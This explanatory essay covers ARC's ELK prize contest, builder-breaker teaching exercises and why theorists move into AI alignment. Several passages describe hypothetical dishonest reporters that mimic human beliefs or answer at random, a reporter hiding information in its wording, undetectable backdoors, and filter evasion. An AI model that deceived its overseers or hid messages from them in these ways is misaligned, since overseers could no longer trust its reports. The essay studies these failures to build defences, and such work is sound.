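In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to train a model to report what it knows. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a major purpose was to help people understand its methods and the "game" it was playing between a builder and a breaker. Entrants needed a strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published, so that the breaker would have to think of a new one, but not a full solution to the problem. ARC invited "dumb" questions and offered feedback on rough outlines. It also told entrants that the breaker would usually assume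 the model does exactly what minimises its training loss, whatever the builder had hoped for.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a final total of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This was a modest research result, but it is more encouraging for teaching, because many people reached the same ideas as the specialists within weeks, though that may only mean the ideas were obvious.

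One contestant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later wrote that most of the value came from seeing the builder-breaker method used. Another person, who was not eligible for a prize, spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on proposals. They came to understand the report well enough to criticize it, but were not excited about any of the resulting ideas.

Other people turned the game into exercises. One exercise, which its author also ran as a workshop, applies the game to whole plans for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced AI. A builder might propose an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The breaker replies that six months later, a competitor could release a dangerous AI that does act. The builder then adds that the first AI could predict the results of the competitor's research and help persuade the competitor to stop, and the breaker tries again.

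Mark Xu, a co-author of the ELK report, describes the work in more detail in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. He divides it into deciding what you want in realistic cases, translating that into simple cases, writing an algorithm for the simple cases, and finding cases where the algorithm fails. He would start to worry after spending about three days on only one of these. His main advice is to be specific. For example, he would rather work with random 1,000-bit strings than "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs", and he would call a string a dog if its first 50 bits are all 1.

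One of Xu's examples has two cameras pointed at a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. An honest reporter should say whether the diamond is there, not whether both cameras show it, because someone may have hacked both. Suppose that a single hack always affects both cameras. Each camera then shows a diamond exactly when "diamond or hack" is true. The two words play identical roles in this description, so a reporter couldn't use it to work out which one is the diamond. In such a case, Xu advises going back to the real situation and asking what the simple model left out.

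### An exercise in three rounds

In this exercise, newcomers try to define what it means for a model to answer honestly. They use the vault example from the ELK report, in which a predictor forecasts what a camera will show and a reporter answers questions about what is really happening. The builder writes a game that an honest reporter should pass, and the breaker tries to describe a specific dishonest reporter that also passes.

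In round one, the adversary may ask any yes-or-no question about the vault. The reporter answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the adversary wins if the answer is false. The builder calls a reporter honest if no efficient adversary wins with more than negligible probability. The breaker's reporter always answers "I don't know", so it never loses, which shows that the definition requires soundness but not completeness. The game is also unplayable, because the challenger often can't tell whether an answer is false. The builder fixes both problems by requiring a "yes" or "no" and limiting the game to situations where people know what happened.

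In round two, the challenger picks one of these situations at random and asks whether the diamond is in the room. The reporter passes if it is right at least 99 per cent of the time. The breaker proposes the human simulator from Christiano and colleagues, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. The simulator passes if people learned what happened by watching the video, but it will still answer "yes" when a thief has fooled the camera.

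The human simulator ignores the predictor's internal calculations, so it gives the same answer whenever people would see the same thing. In round three, the builder can exploit this by adding a second test, with pairs of situations that look identical on video but differ inside the predictor. The reporter must give different answers for the two situations in some of these pairs. An honest reporter will do so if the diamond is safe in one situation and gone in the other. The Alignment Research Center received proposals like this, and its counterexample was a reporter that answers at random.

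Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90 per cent sure that the diamond is there. The breaker's reporter scrambles the predictor's internal state into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if the number is below 0.9. It gives different answers to 18 per cent of the pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the diamond is there in 90 per cent of these situations, an honest reporter also gives different answers to 18 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, so no required percentage can distinguish the two. The breaker's reporter still passes the test from round two, because people are certain about those situations and the scrambled number therefore doesn't affect its answers. In the uncertain situations, its answers don't depend on whether the diamond is there. They are right only 82 per cent of the time, less often than if it always answered "yes".

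Students who want to continue can try the idea behind the largest group of prize-winning entries, which was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter can cheat by hiding information in its wording, so that "yes" and "yes, it is" mean different things to the second AI. If the builder allows only one-word answers, the reporter can hide the information in made-up answers to questions that people can't settle. The builder can then require all the answers to be consistent with one another, but the reporter may still sometimes be able to hide information in its choice among the consistent stories that fit the video. ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries that the first two tricks defeated. It gave prizes to entries that only the third defeated, because that counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption about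 the world.

A similar exercise about encryption ends with a definition that cryptographers still use. Teachers should tell students that nobody knows whether the alignment exercise can end with such a definition.

### Whether the teaching works

There is very little evidence that teaching people cryptographic definitions improves their alignment research, and no published study seems to have tested it. The closest comparison is courses in the "security mindset", the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, but no study seems to have tested whether that habit carries over to alignment either.

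The contest figures can't fill this gap. About 16 per cent of proposals won a prize, but the entrants chose to take part, nobody measured their skill beforehand, and the winners included established researchers such as Abram Demski. Jacob Hilton also won a prize and later worked on ARC's backdoor defence game, though he might well have done that work without the contest. The MIT students' notes show that the students could state other people's definitions precisely, which is easier than inventing one.

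A simple way to test a course is to give students a flawed definition before and after it and count the trivial winners they find. Students should also have to repair the definition, and other people should then try to break the repair. Finding flaws and repairing them should be scored separately, because students might learn to break proposals without learning to build any. Xu says that finding failures is generally much easier than the rest of the work, so beginners will succeed at it first and may never move on. They could become like the people TurnTrout complains about, who reject a whole approach after one counterexample.

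The contest mostly avoided this problem by paying people to build, and the MIT course gives nearly half the grade to a project. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski recommends treating the game as cooperative, since both players want to find something that works. Even good players may miss ideas that come from aimless exploration. A commenter on Xu's essay objected that its advice would have kept Darwin from sailing on the *Beagle*, though Xu had said he was describing only one kind of research.

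Teachers could also require anyone who breaks a proposal to suggest a repair or name an assumption under which it would have worked. Students who get stuck can start with the three responses from the MIT slides.

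## What the cases share and why theorists join

The table compares eight definitions from privacy and AI research with the definition of secure encryption. "Not shown" means there seems to be no published theorem about running several such systems together.

| Case | Adversary | Ideal | Error allowed | Does the guarantee compose? | Formal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, for comparison | Eavesdropper with limited computing power | The ciphertext reveals only the message's length | Negligible | Over many messages, yes; with other components, not always | Yes |
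| Differential privacy | Anyone who sees the output, with any computing power and outside knowledge | The output without one person's record | A factor of e^ε | Yes, the epsilons add | Yes |
| ELK game | Training, imagined at its worst | A reporter that says what the predictor knows | No plausible failure | Not shown | No |
| No-coincidence conjecture | None | Short advice reveals why a circuit has property P | Wrongly accepting 1 per cent of random circuits | Not applicable | Yes |
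| Debate with random checking | Dishonest debater with unlimited computing power | The conclusion that follows from correct answers to all subclaims | A lie may escape any one debate with probability up to 1 − 1/ρᵈ | Partly: repetition catches more lies but rejects more honest answers | Yes, except for human judgement |
| Backdoor defence game | Attacker who chooses the function but not the trigger | The function before the attacker changed it | The defender loses with probability up to δ | Not shown | Yes |
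| Debate safety case | The agent, which may save its errors for one run | An imaginary computation that examines every argument | A stated rate, such as 1 in 10,000 | Only if errors don't cluster | Partly |
| Imitation of a demonstrator | None | The demonstrator does all the work | Very unlikely events may become more likely, within a limit | Not shown | Yes, except for the demonstrator's judgement |
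| AIOracle security | Outsider who may change the data or choose prompts | Whatever the predicate φ accepts | An advantage of up to ε | For a proposer and a checker, failure probabilities add | Yes, except for φ |

Most of these definitions are formal, but four of them depend on human judgement that nobody has formalised. Debate theorists represent this judgement as an oracle that answers questions, Buhl and colleagues as a simulated judge, Cohen and colleagues as a demonstrator, and Villa and colleagues as a predicate that someone else supplies. These stand-ins let researchers prove results without defining good judgement. Nobody has found a similar stand-in for ELK, because its definition would have to specify what a model knows, which nobody can formalise.

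None of the eight definitions uses the cryptographers' standard of negligible error. The ELK game allows no plausible failure, while most of the others allow errors that could matter once they add up. People who use these systems together therefore need to know how the guarantees combine. Differential privacy has a simple rule for combining them, which most of the AI definitions lack.

Cryptographic tools have so far helped attackers more than defenders. Dwork and Naor used a one-time pad to prove that Dalenius's goal cannot be achieved, obfuscation lets an attacker win the backdoor game for general circuits, and time-lock puzzles let one evade filters. Cryptography helps whoever holds a secret, and in these cases the attacker does. The defences rely more on other parts of theoretical computer science, such as learning theory and programs that correct their own errors.

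Researchers also revise these definitions much as Rogaway described for cryptography. ARC changed its conjecture twice because random circuits were too often constant. Outsiders found the error in the stability condition for debate, and others noticed that the definition of an undetectable backdoor lacked a requirement. This way of working has carried over to alignment more consistently than any particular theorem. It may also be why theoretical computer scientists join the field, though there are several other explanations.

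### Evidence for a shared habit

In his slides from late 2025, Vaikuntanathan argues that cryptographers have a role in AI and says they can offer definitions, adversarial thinking, proofs by reduction, and experience in turning hard problems into useful systems. He does not list any particular theorem. The slides are a pitch for cryptography, so they are better evidence of how he thinks cryptographers can contribute than of why any of them moved into AI.

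Goldwasser made a similar case in a 2025 lecture recorded by the University of Oxford. She said the purpose of all cryptographic tools, such as encryption and digital signatures, is to let people use technology they don't trust as if they could trust it. She proposed doing the same for machine learning, using the steps she later taught at MIT. She also said she wanted to work on alignment but would have to define it herself because there were no definitions.

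According to Goldwasser, machine-learning researchers used to object that cryptographers design for an adversary, while machine learning wasn't invented to defeat one. She replied that AI systems are now very attractive targets. She also wants guarantees that don't depend on a particular method of attack. For example, a defence against certain changes to an image may fail if someone puts a patch on a stop sign.

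Goldwasser had given a version of this talk five or six years earlier, without most of the results. She was already applying the method to machine learning when she had few theorems, which is good evidence that the habit came first in her case. But the talk covered privacy, verification and robustness, so it is stronger evidence of her interest in trustworthy AI in general than of an interest in alignment.

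*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023) says that security researchers and cryptographers in groups at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, took relatively well to AI debate and Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, one AI supervises another using a few written principles. This is an impression without figures, and researchers who understand these ideas may still be far from changing careers to work on them.

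The explanation in *Parallels* also differs from Vaikuntanathan's. Security researchers often design systems that divide power between parties with conflicting aims and give each party only the access it needs. They also think about collusion, including attacks in which one party poses as many. Debate and Constitutional AI reminded them of such designs. This is a shared habit too, but it concerns how institutions work more than how to write definitions.

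Some people in alignment look for recruits with a security researcher's habits. *Parallels* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, on protecting passwords. Many people would think of encrypting the password file, but Yudkowsky was interested in those who would think, without having been taught, of adding random data to the passwords, scrambling them, and storing only the result. He suggested that such people might try alignment, although he wasn't very hopeful that they would succeed.

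The founders of a new non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), give the habit explanation most directly. According to its website, they come from cryptography and other fields, and have a record of making vague ideas precise and building something useful from them. They hope to produce breakthroughs comparable to the basic building blocks of cryptography, and to study which guarantees survive composition. They also expect some impossibility results to show that a problem needs reformulating. The website is partly meant to persuade funders and recruits, so we should expect it to emphasise what the founders are good at. The founders also warn there of a limited window of time, which suggests that urgency was part of their motivation.

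### Theorems as an invitation

Scott Aaronson's account fits the theorem explanation better. In *OpenAI!* (2022), he writes that readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI read the exchange and asked Aaronson if he was serious.

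When Aaronson then met AI safety researchers, he found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They asked about three famous results from around 1990:

- IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier who can question one all-powerful prover can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory.
- MIP = NEXP shows that a verifier who questions two provers separately can check even claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.
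- The PCP theorem shows that people can rewrite ordinary proofs so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits.

In his 2025 talk, Aaronson recalled that debate was the direction that most excited OpenAI's alignment team when they recruited him. The team hoped these theorems could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth.

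Aaronson's best-known result in AI safety, a way to watermark text from language models, came from other work. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, then picks one at random. Aaronson proposed making these picks with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The probabilities stay the same, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer, but someone with the key can later test whether the text came from the model. Although cryptographic tools usually help the attacker, this watermark helps the defender because the defender holds the key. OpenAI never used it, though Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar.

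The theorems helped bring Aaronson to OpenAI, but a standard cryptographic tool proved more useful once he was there. Personal ties also mattered, since Christiano had been Aaronson's undergraduate student at MIT. Aaronson says he was following Christiano in bringing complexity theory to AI safety, and credits him with introducing much of this way of thinking to the field through proposals such as debate. If a few people like Christiano had gone elsewhere, OpenAI might never have thought of asking a complexity theorist.

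### Fear and the timing

The habit and the theorems are too old to explain why theorists joined when they did. Cryptographers have worked with definitions since 1982, and the theorems are over thirty years old, whereas AI has changed much more recently. Aaronson had known about the people worried by AI risk since about 2005, but kept his distance because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do. By 2022 he was more optimistic, partly because Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. The arrival of systems like GPT-3 mattered even more to him, because it made the worry seem prudent and let researchers test their intuitions.

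Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, gives a similar account. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced he would work on safety at OpenAI. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed, then began using it and watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He now thinks uncontrolled AI could endanger humanity. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time.

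Tsimerman criticizes current practice much as a cryptographer might. In Qubit's account, he says that developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less leave it at that if it behaves well for long enough. He would prefer strict procedures that prevent a model from doing certain things until some other condition holds, though he admits that this is much easier to say than to do. He became known for using ideas from mathematical logic in geometry, so cryptographers aren't the only ones who want a stronger guarantee than passing tests, and the wish may be common among people who prove theorems.

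Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join ARC because he was afraid of what AI might do, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times article. When a visiting statistician told him that AI was solving in hours problems he had expected to spend years on, Winer said that he had been through the same thing and that it hurt one's pride. But he was far more worried about a future in which he and everyone he knew would die. Fear seems to explain why he left physics, but not why he chose ARC, a theoretical group with eight employees, over a laboratory that runs experiments. A taste for theory could explain that choice, though not why he left physics.

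Fear of losing one's work may also push people towards safety. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes its author's colleagues as alarmed by AI's new proofs. It says that a year ago they met warnings about AI with incredulous stares, and that they still stare but now also ask what they should do. Not all mathematicians are this worried. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026), a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at that summer's international congress, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. Tsimerman was more pessimistic, and told the reporter that he was using the publicity from his prize to steer people into AI safety.

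### Money and ready-made problems

Theorists can now also get paid to work on alignment. Aaronson has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and two-year postdoctoral fellows. ARC was offering ten-week visits that could lead to permanent jobs. It asked for a strong background in mathematics or a related field, such as theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but not for experience in cryptography.

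Instead of taking up the post at OpenAI, Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (2026). The institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. The Logic reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026) says that the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, so it will depend heavily on other researchers to find mistakes after publication.

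British public money is available too. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. One aims to formalise the ELK problem. UK AISI's Alignment Project also funds outside research.

We can't tell from such figures how many theorists came for the money. A grant may attract someone who had no interest in alignment, or it may free someone who already wanted to work on it. The second is plausible for Aaronson, who already had a permanent university post and had spent two years at OpenAI before he got the grant. The grant's role is harder to judge for a doctoral student choosing between several funded topics.

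Many theorists also need a problem they can start on. UK AISI has published several for people who know cryptography or information theory:

- Is there a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but can't efficiently learn? Christiano and colleagues found only a contrived one.
- One of the 2022 constructions of an undetectable backdoor needs a network built from cosines. Can someone insert such a backdoor into a more ordinary network?
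- How much can a model hide in normal-looking text? Cryptographically strong methods for hiding messages usually need circuits much deeper than a language model's, so a model may not be able to learn them.

A theorist can work on any of these cases without deciding what alignment is or playing the builder-breaker game, because other people have already turned a vague worry into a question with an answer. Few people seem able to pose such questions. In 2025 Aaronson asked the alignment community to send his group problems, and hoped the group could become a kind of "theory consulting shop". *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's page on a six-week programme in late 2025, says that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way to start.

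This suggests a more modest version of the habit explanation. A few people with the habit of writing definitions may create problems that many more theorists can then work on, even if they don't share the habit. Those theorists might come because of fear, money or curiosity, and stay because they had found a good problem. This version fits the accounts above better than the claim that theorists join because they recognise a familiar way of thinking, though the evidence for it is still thin.

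### Obstacles to joining

The shared habit may not make alignment easy for cryptographers and complexity theorists to enter. Christiano predicted in 2021 that they would not quickly feel at home there, because alignment researchers work with stories that can never be fully precise. Theorists have joined since then, but much of their work concerns debate protocols, backdoor games and circuits, where the imprecise part is missing or hidden inside an oracle. ARC has also moved from stories towards formal conjectures. Christiano's forecast therefore looks at least partly right, although nobody seems to have counted how many theorists tried the less precise work and gave up.

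Aaronson's experience also suggests that it is hard for theorists to enter the field. He joined OpenAI to find out what complexity theory could contribute, and in 2025 he said he still had no "systematic answer", only a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or might help. He added that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, and he feared that methods that only work empirically would stop working against a superintelligence. That fear is a reason for theorists to join, though they still have to work out what to do.

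The habits of cryptography may hinder alignment research. Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as "theory first", adversarial and maximalistic, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. He tells cryptographers they may need to think differently because the models, goals and adversaries are different. A cryptographer who refuses to build anything before settling the definition could wait a very long time in alignment, while someone who accepts a rough definition and improves it later can do more in the meantime. Goldwasser allows for this approach when she says that a first definition may not be the right one.

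### How to tell the explanations apart

The available accounts come almost entirely from people who joined, often while they were recruiting others or explaining themselves to the press. Theorists who looked at alignment and turned it down have had less reason to publish their thoughts, and some who joined haven't explained themselves either. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, has been at OpenAI since January 2024. He lists four cryptography courses between 2016 and 2021 on his CV, which fits the habit explanation well, but he also taught the theory of machine learning in 2021 and 2023, which could have led him to OpenAI just as well. His short biography mentions that he works on alignment and safety there but gives no reason. Brown-Cohen, who worked on two of the main debate protocols, doesn't seem to have published his reasons.

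A better test would compare fields. Suppose a funder offers the same alignment fellowship to 200 cryptographers, 200 complexity theorists and 200 number theorists. Complexity theorists know IP = PSPACE at least as well as cryptographers do, but usually spend less time describing adversaries. If 30 cryptographers accept and only 10 people from each of the other fields, the habit of describing adversaries probably matters, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. If 30 cryptographers, 30 complexity theorists and 10 number theorists accept, shared theorems look more important. If the numbers are similar in all three fields, fear and money are better explanations. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the fields also differ in other ways, such as how easily their members find jobs.

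An experiment could avoid this difficulty by varying the invitation. UK AISI could write two versions of its question about backdoors and learning, one describing a game between an attacker and a defender and the other a possible extension of known theorems about learning. It could send each theorist one version at random and count the replies. If cryptographers replied much more often to the game version, that would suggest the game framing helps attract them. But the experiment would measure only initial interest, and many people who reply to an interesting question never change field.

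The timing of applications would help measure the effects of fear and money. If applications rise after a striking AI result or a serious incident, before new funding appears, fear is a likely cause. If they rise only when a new grant programme opens, the money or the problems published with it probably matter more. A funder could separate those two by publishing its problems several months before offering grants.

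Jackson reports that MAISI's first research semester begins in January 2027. The institute could ask its visitors on arrival why they came. A year after their funding ends, it could check who is still working on alignment and on which problems.
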